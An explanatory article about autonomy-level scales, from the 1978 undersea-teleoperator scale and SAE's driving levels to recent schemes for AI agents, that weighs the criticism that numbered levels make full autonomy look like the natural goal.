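# Autonomy levels for AI and the criticism that they make full autonomy the goal

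## What autonomy levels are and what critics object to

Autonomy levels are numbered scales that rank automated systems by how much a person still does. The lowest level means full human control, and the highest is usually called full autonomy, though its definition varies between scales. The idea dates from 1978, when two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-step scale for remote-controlled undersea machines. Cars got their own scale in the 2010s, which the US road-safety regulator adopted, and researchers now propose scales for AI software that acts on a user's behalf.

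Some automation researchers dislike these schemes. They generally object that a numbered sequence ending in a machine that needs no people makes removing people look like the natural end of progress. A scheme's implied endpoint is the suggestion that progress leads, and should lead, to the top level. Critics mean different things by this objection, and each meaning calls for different evidence. The history of the scales helps to separate these meanings, because the people who created the early scales had a purpose other than setting a goal.

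### Where the numbered scales came from

Before 1978, engineers tended to ask whether a person or a machine should do each task. The best-known aid to that choice was a pair of lists that Paul Fitts published in 1951. He listed people as better at detecting faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. A designer who works from such lists assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine.

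When *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) appeared, divers were close to the depths at which their work became unacceptably dangerous, and no robot could do varied jobs on the seabed alone. Engineers did have teleoperators (vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance) and computers small and cheap enough to take over part of the control. The report reviewed how a person and a computer might share searching, recovering objects and handling them under water. Much of it deals with supervisory control, in which a person instructs a semi-autonomous machine, watches it and steps in from time to time. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank had proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not.

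Most later authors know the ten steps from the summary in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). In the case of a program that handles someone's email, the program gives no help at level 1, and the person writes every reply. At level 2 it offers a full set of possible replies, at level 3 a short selection, and at level 4 a single draft. At level 5 it sends the draft if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to stop the message, then sends it. At levels 7 to 9 it sends the message first and reports afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

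Two decades later, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reworked the idea so they could run experiments with it. They split control of any system into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Each level assigns these functions to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people then performed a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed during some trials.

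Performance did not improve steadily with more automation. It improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but if the automation then failed, people who had not been doing that part of the task recovered worse. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people had a lighter workload and understood the situation better, but overall performance rose only slightly. The study tested thirty people on one simulated task, which is too little to settle how to design a cockpit or a control room. It does show that the scale was meant for finding where in a task automation helps and where it hurts, with the middle levels as serious candidates.

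Sheridan has tried to limit what people read into his scale. In his book he answers the complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance by saying that the original paper was never meant to give any. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, an attack on the driving levels, quote him from 2018 as saying that he never meant the idea as "a prescription for designing automation". He was recalling his intentions decades later, while under criticism, and these statements fit a little awkwardly with his work in between. The model he published with Parasuraman and colleagues does advise designers. They present it as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. The question of extent has many possible answers, though, and they ask it because automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them.

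### Capability, permission and the user's part

The newer schemes concern AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal over several steps. In practice, the term is used more loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard meaning and compare two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of the definition, so a program that checks with its user at every step seems like a lesser agent, or not quite one, even before any levels are assigned. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid this by defining an agent more broadly, as a compound software system that contains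 one or more AI models and operates and takes actions in an environment.

The email program could also be an agent that can read the inbox, check the calendar, write a reply and send it. These abilities are its capability, which is what a system can do, whatever its owner allows. If the developer sets it to wait for the user's approval before sending any message, that setting fixes its permitted autonomy, which is how far a system may act without a person in a given use. The user role is the part the person plays while the system works, and here the user is an approver. If the developer lets the same assistant send replies without approval, the user becomes an observer, who may or may not look through the outbox, but the underlying model is the same. A much better model could also write much better replies and still have to wait for approval.

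Feng and colleagues base their scheme on this separation. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and they number five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they describe how an agent with the same model and tools would handle the same request, a question about the economic impact of generative AI, at each level. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows or shrinks with the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. In the email case, removing the send function would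 reduce agency, and requiring approval would reduce autonomy.

In Feng and colleagues' definition, a "user" may be another AI agent. An agent that consulted a second agent before every step would therefore rank low on their scale, even if no person took part. Because the criticism of autonomy levels is about removing people, "permitted autonomy" in that criticism has to mean freedom from human involvement in particular.

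The distinction between capability and permission also explains part of the disagreement. If a scale ranks capability, a higher level means that a system can do more, which most readers will see as an achievement, but if it ranks permission, a higher level means fewer restrictions, which may be good or bad depending on the job. When a scale doesn't make clear which of the two it ranks, readers can mistake fewer restrictions for an achievement.

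### Three criticisms, and a claim of another kind

The most literal version of the criticism is that the text of a scheme ranks the top level as best, for instance by describing it as the goal or as the mature form of the technology. This has to be checked separately in each scheme's text. The early scales do well on this test, since a top level at which the computer ignores the person does not read as a recommendation. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a "double-edged sword" and say that their sketches of each level are not recommendations. Even the driving standard, the usual target of the criticism, includes a caveat, quoted by Canellas and Haga, that it "is not a specification and imposes no requirements".

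Some critics object to the format, holding that a single numbered line from human control to machine control suggests an endpoint, whatever caveats accompany it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) makes this criticism of the 1978 scale. He grants that later researchers refined it by dividing automation into stages, and he quotes Sheridan's surprise that people took the level descriptions so seriously, but he maintains that "the underlying message is that the goal is full automation/autonomy". Both can be right, since Sheridan is describing what the scale was meant to convey and Shneiderman is describing what its layout conveys to people who never read the report.

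According to the form criticism, a layout of levels can suggest that full autonomy is the goal, partly because it puts the levels in order. A nominal scale only names categories, while an ordinal scale also ranks them. The ten steps of 1978 are ranked by the computer's share, which grows with each step, and the criticism is that readers mistake this for a ranking by merit. The names of the levels can add to this impression, since autonomy scales tend to use words like "partial" and "full", and "partial" already sounds unfinished. A sceptic can point out that thermometers are numbered too and nobody takes the highest temperature as a target, but the steps of a thermometer have no such names.

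Shneiderman puts more weight on the use of a single scale. Such a scale makes designers choose a point between human control and computer automation, where more of one means less of the other. He admits that his own textbook taught it that way. His alternative has two axes, one for human control and one for automation, so a design can score high on both. A surgical robot automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. People who use cameras and lifts welcome the automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. If he is right, the top of a single scale is a poor guide to where improvement leads, because many of the best designs don't fall on that scale. He offers no test of how readers understand a numbered list. Someone could run one by showing people the same descriptions with and without the numbers and asking which system is the most advanced.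 Without such a test, the criticism of the scales' form rests on plausibility and on how people have talked about them.

The strongest version of the criticism is that the schemes change what engineers build, what regulators allow and what investors fund. This is a causal claim, so neither the text nor the layout of a scheme can establish it. Canellas and Haga come close to making it. They describe what human-factors researchers call leftover allocation, where designers automate every task the technology permits and assume that the human will do the rest. They treat both the design of partly automated cars and the fatal crashes in them as symptoms of the levels framework. The harm that concerns them occurs at the middle levels, where a person must watch a machine for long periods, which people do badly, and take over without warning. On that point they can draw on research going back to the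 1950s.

The claim that the levels influence design is much less secure. Canellas and Haga themselves cite a task force set up in 1989 by the Air Transport Association of America, an airline trade body. It found that the aviation industry had thought it appropriate to automate as much as possible during the 1970s and early 1980s, before there were numbered levels for cars. For AI agents, there is another possible explanation. Feng and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on automating whole tasks partly because the standard benchmarks score how accurately an agent completes a task on its own. If that is the main cause, rewriting or abolishing the levels would change little. The criticism that levels steer developers toward full autonomy does have some support in a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which Shneiderman quotes. The board judged levels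 of autonomy unproductive as the basis for a development roadmap, which implies that people had been using them as one.

These criticisms are often accompanied by a separate claim that nobody should build top-level systems. Researchers argued this about fully autonomous AI agents in 2025. Their claim is about the systems, whereas the wording, form and steering criticisms are about the schemes, so a person can consistently accept it and reject all three. Such a person might even value the levels, because a rule against the top level needs a definition of it. A person can also criticize a scheme and still accept full autonomy in some systems. Shneiderman objects to the one-line scale but accepts full computer control for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, where no human could react in time. Showing that a numbered list misleads its readers would therefore not show that autonomous agents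 are dangerous, and evidence of danger would not show that any scheme recommends them.

Defenders of the schemes mainly reply that levels only describe what systems can do and leave open what anyone ought to build. They also argue that developers and users can choose how much autonomy a system has in each use, so a more capable system doesn't commit anyone to a higher level.

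## How numbered driving levels came to imply a direction of progress

The best-known autonomy levels are the ones for cars. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, first published them in January 2014 and has revised them several times since. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), Level 0 means that the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and corrects the car. From Level 3 up, the car does all the driving whenever the system is on. A Level 3 car can still prompt the user to take over if something fails or if it reaches the limits of the places, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 4 car also works only within such conditions, but it has to handle these situations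 without the user, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can go wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

*It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) makes the fullest case that these levels imply an endpoint. Stayton and Stilgoe, both social researchers, had spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving cars. They begin with what they call myths of autonomy, the beliefs that automation increases in a straight line, directly displaces human work, and will continue until no humans are left in the system. These beliefs did not start with SAE, but they see a problem in how well its six-step scale fits them. The car takes on more of the driving at each step, until at the last there is no driver. Once journalists, officials and developers adopted the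 engineers' vocabulary, they could treat the levels as stages in a progression that people already expected.

The two researchers argue that this idea of progress affects research and investment. If progress means a higher number, the obvious investments are more data, sensors and computing power for the car. Digital links between vehicles, detailed maps and equipment in the road may be just as valuable for making automated driving work, but developers give them less attention because they don't make a car look more independent.

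This last part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. Stayton and Stilgoe report first-hand how people in the industry talk, based on interviews, but they don't compare what firms spent before and after 2014, or look at a field that never had levels. Their evidence is equally consistent with companies buying the same sensors without the levels.

### Where Level 5 came from

In 2013 an expert group at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, ranked automated driving from "driver only" to "full automation". Even in the top category, the system had limits, and it was supposed to detect when it reached them and return the car to a safe state. The same year the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own levels, numbered 0 to 4, with "full automation" at Level 4.

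SAE largely adopted the German levels. According to SAE International, its committee added a sixth level that the Germans had not described, changed the names accordingly, and drew distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". The Germans' "full" automation became SAE's "high" automation, and "full" moved up to the new Level 5. A car that could drive itself around one city centre and stop safely when something broke was at the top of the German scale but one level below the top of SAE's. The international carmakers' association later added a sixth level to its own version to match.

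SAE had decent reasons for including Level 5. A Level 4 car cannot make some trips, so only a Level 5 car would give someone who cannot drive the same mobility as a driver. SAE also wanted to stop people from describing a slow shuttle in a fenced-off district as fully automated. Level 5 made the labels more accurate, but it also ended the scale at a machine that nobody had built. Stayton and Stilgoe think this turned a description into a goal.

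### The disclaimer and its readers

SAE International recognized early that its levels could be read as a direction of progress. *Automated Driving* (2014), its summary of the first edition, called the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and said that they implied no particular order of market introduction. The 2018 edition goes further, with a heading that calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories without ranking them, as blood groups do. As Stayton and Stilgoe quote it, SAE does not mean the numbers to represent "merit, technical sophistication, or order of deployment".

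Stayton and Stilgoe think the disclaimer failed because it goes against people's intuitions about numbered categories, and because people kept using the levels as a ranking. SAE's levels also do have an order. At each step the system keeps the roles it had at the step below and gains another. It controls both steering and speed, then watches the road as well, then handles its own failures, and finally works in all ordinary conditions. The levels therefore form an ordinal scale of how much of the driving the machine does. SAE can fairly deny that a larger share is better, harder to build or due to arrive later, but calling the levels "nominal" also denies that they have an order. The names "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" also make sense only as a sequence.

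There is some indirect evidence of how readers interpret the numbers. Under the same heading, SAE International tells people not to describe a feature as Level 2.5 or 4.7. SAE probably included this instruction because some people were using fractions, which make sense only to someone who thinks of the levels as points along a line. SAE also says it revised the document partly to clear up "frequently misunderstood concepts". PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, complains of significant confusion and even abuse of the terminology in its short post *Safe Autonomy*, but gives no figures.

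The surveys that critics cite show that people misjudge what their cars can do. Stayton and Stilgoe point to one in which consumers were confused about whether they could already buy a self-driving car. Canellas and Haga cite another, of 1,212 owners of partly automated cars, which found drivers willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system was on. These surveys can't show that the numbered levels are the cause, because advertising and product names could mislead people in the same way. The claim that the numbers themselves make readers expect or want full autonomy is plausible, but it still rests on intuition.

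There is better evidence that people inside the industry misuse the levels. SAE assigns a level to each feature, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 parking. Stayton and Stilgoe found that people in the industry often call a whole vehicle "Level Four", including test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. They say that a car that needs a backup driver can be Level 3 at most under SAE's definitions.

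SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that they reflect what the manufacturer intends the feature to do. Under that rule, a manufacturer could label a prototype Level 4 because it intends the finished car to drive itself, even while a person has to sit ready to catch the prototype's mistakes. The critics therefore probably have a stronger case against the scheme than against the developers, because a reader can't tell from the number whether it describes what the car can do now or what its manufacturer intends it to do.

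### Level 3 can be harder than Level 4

Stayton and Stilgoe report that people in the field often describe being surprised to discover that Level 3 cars might be harder to make than Level 4 cars. A Level 3 system has to hand control to a person who has had no duty to watch the road, while a Level 4 system never depends on that person. If difficulty rose with the level number, a Level 3 car would be easier to make, and engineers could treat it as a step toward Level 4.

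In the lecture slides *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* (roughly, "Automated driving for what, and for whom?"), Inagaki (2018) notes that a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers 333 metres in ten seconds. A user given ten seconds' warning has that distance in which to grasp the situation and take the wheel. In SAE's basic design, the system switches off an appropriate time after asking the user to take over, and if the user hasn't responded, nobody is driving. SAE allows for a backup that stops the car in its lane, but Level 3 doesn't require one.

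Inagaki, an automation researcher at the University of Tsukuba, had analysed this handover with Sheridan, the co-author of the 1978 scale. They compared SAE's basic design with three alternatives, which they placed on a version of that scale:

- At step 5, the car stays in control until it has confirmed that the user is driving, and if the user never responds it brings itself to a safe state.
- At step 6, the car gives the user a fixed time to refuse the handover, and if the user neither refuses nor takes over, it switches off.
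- At step "6.5", the car announces the handover and switches off almost at once.

They scored the designs with a utility function, which values each possible outcome and weights it by its probability. Step 5 scored highest, followed by step 6, SAE's basic design, and step 6.5. The step 5 design was no longer Level 3, because it never leaves the user without help. It wasn't Level 4 either, because SAE's 2016 definition required a Level 4 car to manage without asking for help. SAE's first edition had counted a car like this as high automation. Inagaki concludes that Level 3 is not a goal worth pursuing, that a higher level is not a better one, and that "modes" might have been a better word than "levels".

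The ranking comes from a model, so it depends on the values Inagaki and Sheridan gave the outcomes. Experiments on how people supervise automation, however, give independent reasons to distrust sudden handovers. Inagaki and Sheridan used one numbered scale to find the fault in another, and the design they ranked best had the lowest number of the three alternatives. So a numbered scale doesn't have to push its users toward more automation if they use it to ask how much automation a task needs.

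A second reason the numbers don't track difficulty is that driving conditions vary. In the next edition of its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International notes that Level 4 vehicles have run on enclosed courses for decades, as airport shuttles and people movers. A physical barrier keeps everything else off the track, so the driving is simple. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, must meet what SAE calls a "significantly higher technological bar". SAE and its critics agree about this but disagree about whether numbered levels are a good way to tell people.

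### Does an unconditional level make sense?

In 2017 John Krafcik, then head of the self-driving company Waymo, told technology conferences that "fully self-driving cars are here". A year later he told a panel that the industry might never reach Level 5, that it was "sort of silly" to think about it, and that autonomy would always be constrained in some way. Stayton and Stilgoe open their case with this episode and go further than Krafcik. They argue that a car that copes with Phoenix would be helpless in Rome or New Delhi. Every automated system works because of constraints on where and how it runs, they say, so a category for a system without constraints is nonsensical.

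Their best examples come from railways. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987. Both use quite simple automation, which works because the railway keeps other traffic out and everyone involved knows what the trains can do.

The argument conflates two claims, that nobody can build a Level 5 car and that the idea of one is incoherent. The first is a forecast that engineering may prove wrong. The second doesn't hold under SAE International's definition, which requires less than the word "unconditional" suggests. A Level 5 car has to drive anywhere in its own region of the world where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. It doesn't have to handle white-out snowstorms, flooded roads or glare ice, and under the 2018 edition it can still count as Level 5 if its maker confines it to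 the United States for legal or business reasons. This standard is demanding but meaningful. On that reading, the Phoenix car's trouble in New Delhi would not disqualify it from Level 5.

The public version of the levels leaves out these limits. On the chart in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 5 system does all the driving "under all conditions and on all roadways", a category that Stayton and Stilgoe call nonsensical. Many more people will read a one-page chart than a forty-page standard.

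Stayton and Stilgoe want to ask under what conditions a vehicle works, rather than how autonomous it is. They want developers to stop using numbered levels that rank categories by difficulty and value. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own tracks at Heathrow Airport were both "Level Four", though they had little in common. A useful description would give the place, the type of road, the road rules and infrastructure the vehicle relies on, and what it needs other road users to do. It would also make clear whether a company is testing the vehicle or offering it as a service.

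SAE already accepts much of this criticism. The 2021 edition of its standard treats the division of roles between person and system as independent of the operating conditions, and SAE acknowledges that it combines the two into one set of levels "for simplicity". It adds that an accurate description of a Level 1 to Level 4 feature needs both the level and the operating conditions. This is part of the remedy, but people tend to leave out the conditions. SAE describes them in less detail than the levels because they vary so widely, and a long list of conditions would be less convenient than a single digit.

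Describing conditions also might not remove the sense of direction. Conditions can be broader or narrower, so a company could present each new city or type of weather as a step towards driving everywhere. Stayton and Stilgoe themselves recommend a scheme that sorts stretches of road into levels by how well they support automated vehicles.

### The Pentagon's roadmaps

The evidence that people treated levels as a plan is better for the US military than for the car industry. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board examined the armed forces' work on unmanned vehicles and reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies on levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), describes services, and even groups within one service, spending significant time and money on defining autonomy and building roadmaps from the definitions. The services had turned the steps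 of Sheridan's scale into development milestones, though he meant the scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment.

According to the task force, a drone has no single level of autonomy because it carries out many functions at once, and its crew can delegate some while keeping control of others. The division of work also changes between take-off, the mission itself and landing. Developers who aim for the next level add whatever computer functions it seems to need, without asking which combination of person and machine would do the job best. The result is a brittle design that needs extra staff to fill the gaps. The task force recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels and examine, for each design, which person in the chain of command shares the work, how the sharing changes over the mission, and what the design gives up in return for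 more automation.

The task force found that the armed forces were underusing proven functions such as automated take-off and landing, and it wanted them to use more. It also worried that levels were adding to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits, and it told them that "there exist no fully autonomous systems". Stayton and Stilgoe, by contrast, think the levels make full autonomy look attractive. In both cases the format draws attention to the machine alone, and readers' reactions to that depend on who they are.

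The task force had seen the services use levels this way, so its report is stronger evidence of misuse than an argument about how the numbering looks. Its claim that the roadmaps caused brittle designs is harder to check, because the task force also blames hurried wartime deployment and a purchasing process that put vehicles before software, and either could have caused the same failures.

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and two other researchers in human-machine interaction took up the report and made a more theoretical case. Their paper, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), lists the idea that levels are useful for roadmaps as one of the myths. It splits autonomy into self-sufficiency (how well a machine can look after itself) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). These correspond closely to capability and permitted autonomy. NASA's early Mars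 rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, because the consequences of a mistake were so serious, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. Such a rover is high in self-sufficiency but low in self-directedness, so it has no clear place on a single scale.

Bradshaw and colleagues therefore object that levels "aren't consistently ordinal". SAE also denies that its levels are a ranking but keeps the numbers, while Bradshaw and colleagues see a reason to give them up. They also object, among other things, that levels lack guidance for designers and assume that people and machines divide up tasks, when they often have to work on the same one together. Three of the same researchers had argued in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that even the approaches meant to make machines better teammates used levels as the benchmark for the machine's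 performance.

They also criticise the goal of full autonomy itself. Most autonomy research, they write, has gone on "as if full machine autonomy" were a holy grail, mainly to save on salaries. They accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some jobs, such as certain kinds of factory work. Elsewhere, they argue, new automation tends to give people different work, and organisations use any gain in efficiency to demand more. This criticism would apply even if nobody had numbered the levels of autonomy. It also suggests a rival explanation for the steering that Stayton and Stilgoe describe, since employers who want a smaller wage bill have a reason to pursue full autonomy without a scale.

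### The case for keeping levels

By 2018 some human-factors researchers wanted to drop levels, and a journal in the field devoted a special issue to the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning asked in their title whether to throw "the baby out with the bathwater". Lee warned that assigning functions to a machine creates new work for the people who manage it. Sheridan himself gave the driving levels as an example of levels that did not suit their context. Endsley and Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment, argued against abandoning levels.

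That experiment illustrates what would be lost. The two researchers needed a graded description of who did what so that they could vary it and measure where in a task automation helps and where it hurts. Critics of a one-line scale can accept that and still ask for a better scale, and Canellas and Haga recommend the special issue partly for its ideas on how to modify levels to take account of human abilities. But the dispute was mainly about tools for researchers and designers, so even if Endsley and Kaber were clearly right, how the public interprets a number on a car would remain an open question.

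SAE's defence is more practical. The first purposes listed in its standard, J3016, are to clarify the human driver's role and to settle which systems a law or regulation covers. Another is to provide a shorthand that saves time. Legal questions were there from the start, since the German report that SAE drew on was about the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE's tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how the standard first gave engineers common terms and later recognised the human roles as well. This is SAE's own account, but successive editions of the standard do show growing attention to the user.

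NHTSA's chart shows how the levels divide responsibility. Up to Level 2, the driver is fully responsible ("You drive, you monitor"). At Level 3, the system drives, but the user must be available to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system is fully responsible for the driving while it is on. These boundaries are much more useful to drivers, insurers and courts than a vague word like "self-driving".

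The boundaries also create problems for the driver. Canellas and Haga describe the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018 while he was using a Level 2 system. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if he wasn't paying attention. The company could rely on a clear rule that a Level 2 driver must watch the road, but the rule couldn't make a person good at watching for hours with nothing to do. SAE says its assignment of roles is technical and not legal, so a court still has to decide who was at fault. At Level 3 even the rule is unclear. Inagaki asks whether a user who is allowed to stop watching the road could still be negligent for failing to foresee a danger.

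Dividing responsibility requires clear boundaries between categories, but not numbers. NHTSA's phrases for the driver's role mark those boundaries at least as well as the numbers do. PAVE's post proposes changing to categories that describe what the driver has to do, which would keep the division of responsibility without a Level 5 to aim for.

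## What full autonomy means in different schemes

Several autonomy scales for AI agents are based on SAE's levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted those levels to agents in general, and Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, did much the same for machines that work alongside people. A car has one familiar job, so SAE could define its top level as doing that job wherever a skilled driver could. An AI agent may book flights, analyse data or repair software, so no single job can define its full autonomy. Researchers have to define the top level for agents by other criteria, and they have chosen different ones.

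### Six top levels

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the first level, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between branches that a developer wrote; at the third, it picks which function to run and with what inputs; and at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The paper gives a line of example code for each level, so an engineer could often place an agent by reading its source code.

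At Level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, the user is an observer who can read the agent's activity logs but can't give it instructions or change its course. The agent has to get past any obstacle on its own. The user's only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at oversight by the principal, the person or group the agent acts for. Their levels run from A.0 to A.5, and an A.5 system "is able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". Because "able" refers to capability, it is unclear whether A.5 covers a system that could work unsupervised but has a supervisor anyway.

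Mirsky's scale measures how far a machine makes decisions independently of its human teammates. Two of the six levels have "full autonomy" in their names. A Level 4 machine has full autonomy under constraints, like a warehouse robot that runs the inventory inside a fenced building while supervisors can override it. A Level 5 machine has full autonomy in all conditions, like a digital agronomist that decides when to plant, irrigate and harvest, and revises its long-term strategy, without needing human oversight. Full autonomy on this scale therefore means independence from the machine's users but not from its designers, since Mirsky assumes that even the agronomist will keep to its "persistent mission" and wants human designers to retain ultimate control over what any such system does.

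Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, mainly rank progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They add a separate autonomy scale for who leads when a person and an AI system work together. Its top level is "AI as an Agent", which they describe as "fully autonomous AI". They expect this level to become practical only with systems that match or beat 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Their example, an autonomous personal assistant, is marked "not yet unlocked". A system at this level would still know when to consult people.

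The last of the six schemes comes from ExxonMobil, which has to approve or refuse real projects. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company rates what an agent can do on one scale and what it is permitted to do on another. At A5, the top of the permission scale, nicknamed "mind off", people write the policies and boundaries beforehand, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them with nobody supervising the steps. The scale measures delegated authority, and the organisation that delegates it stays accountable for the results.

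| Scheme | Top level | What the scale counts | What people still do at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agent: the model creates and runs new code | Control over the program and its code | Make the request |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5, user as observer | The user's role | Read the logs and, in an emergency, switch the agent off |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.5, full autonomy | Oversight by the principal, mixed with ability | Nothing that the definition requires |
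| Mirsky | L5, full autonomy in all conditions | Independence from human teammates | Design the system and give it a mission |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 5, AI as an agent | Who leads the interaction, with capability as a precondition | Answer when the system consults them |
| Zheng and colleagues | A5, "mind off" | Authority that an organisation delegates | Set policies and answer for the outcome |

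People still have some role at the top level of most of these scales, which weakens the criticism that such schemes end in a machine with no people around it. Specialist schemes differ even more. In *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), which covers agents that manage and analyse data, Level 5 is the "ultimate level", at which agents invent new methods, "making any form of human involvement unnecessary", and the criticism fully applies to that wording. By contrast, the top level for medical agents in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) is called "Fully Autonomous Operation" but keeps minimal human oversight, regulatory limits and a rule for passing exceptional cases to a person.

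Whether a system counts as fully autonomous can depend on whether it has an off-switch. A governance framework from Singapore, quoted in *Mind The Gap* (2026), has a "human-out-of-the-loop" category for AI systems that have full control "without the option of human override". An agent at Feng and colleagues' top level would arguably fall outside that category because its user can still shut it down.

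### Two definitions in one paper

Mitchell and colleagues define their top level in two ways. In their table of levels, a fully autonomous agent is one whose model "creates & executes new code". In their introduction, they argue against "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The second definition excludes agents that write and execute code only within predefined constraints, while the first includes them.

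Suppose someone uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and asks for a chart. The model writes a short program, runs it in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and returns the picture. The table's definition makes this a fully autonomous agent, on the same level as one that can write and run any code without restriction on a company's servers. The introduction's definition excludes it because the program stays within the limits the developer set.

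Mitchell and colleagues use the table's version of full autonomy again when they discuss security. They write that developers of agents at the four lower levels control the code that the agent can access, so those developers can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code, they argue, can cause breaches that its developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues are right that developers can't review code that doesn't exist yet. But cutting off the network blocks outside communication whatever code the agent writes, so some of the protection that they credit to the lower levels is also available at the top.

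If the introduction's definition is right, none of the scale's five levels describes a model that writes code within fixed limits. Such a model does more than an agent at the fourth level, where people decide what functions exist, and less than an agent with no limits. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably call it "semi-autonomous", their term for systems that retain some human control.

The introduction is also unclear in two smaller ways. "Capable of" might include an agent that stays within its limits but could break out of them, in which case the rating depends on how strong the barrier is as well as on how the developer set up the agent. "Their own code" could mean code the agent has written or the code it consists of. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) describes the top level as agents that rewrite their own code, which is a much narrower group. The sample code in the table doesn't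 support that reading, because there the model writes a program at a user's request.

### One coding agent on six scales

A software company in 2026 might give a coding agent a bug report. The agent works on a copy of the code in an isolated workspace, where it writes a fix, runs it, reads the errors and tries again without asking anyone. It then submits the change, and a person decides whether to merge it into the product's code. None of the six papers rates exactly this agent, so its levels have to be worked out from each paper's definitions, and some are debatable.

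An agent that creates and runs new code is at the top level of the table by Mitchell and colleagues, even if a person can throw away everything it has done. The table lists the "system" as being in control at that level, which is wrong about such an agent. By the definition in their introduction, the agent isn't fully autonomous, and it falls between the fourth and fifth levels.

In Feng and colleagues' scheme, it is most likely at Level 4, where the user is an approver who signs off on consequential actions. A user who regularly sends the work back with comments and requests for changes is closer to the consultant at Level 3. Using public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025, they rated the coding agents Devin and SWE Agent at Level 4 and GitHub's Copilot agent at Level 3.

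Their proposed test could lead to a third answer. In what they call an assisted evaluation, an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involved, and if it succeeds often enough on all of them, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise the testers add a little more help in each round until it succeeds. If success means that the repaired program passes its tests, a good coding agent might be rated Level 5 in the first round, even though its developer requires a human decision before every merge. They base their definition of autonomy on the developer's design, but this test measures how little help the agent needs, which is much closer to capability.

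The agent fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 best. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for "critical determinations", which here include the decision to merge. They gave the same rating to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with access to tools. There is also a case for A.4, the level they gave to Waymo's cars. An A.4 system does everything itself in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight outside them. For this agent, those circumstances would be work inside its workspace, and the principal would oversee anything beyond it.

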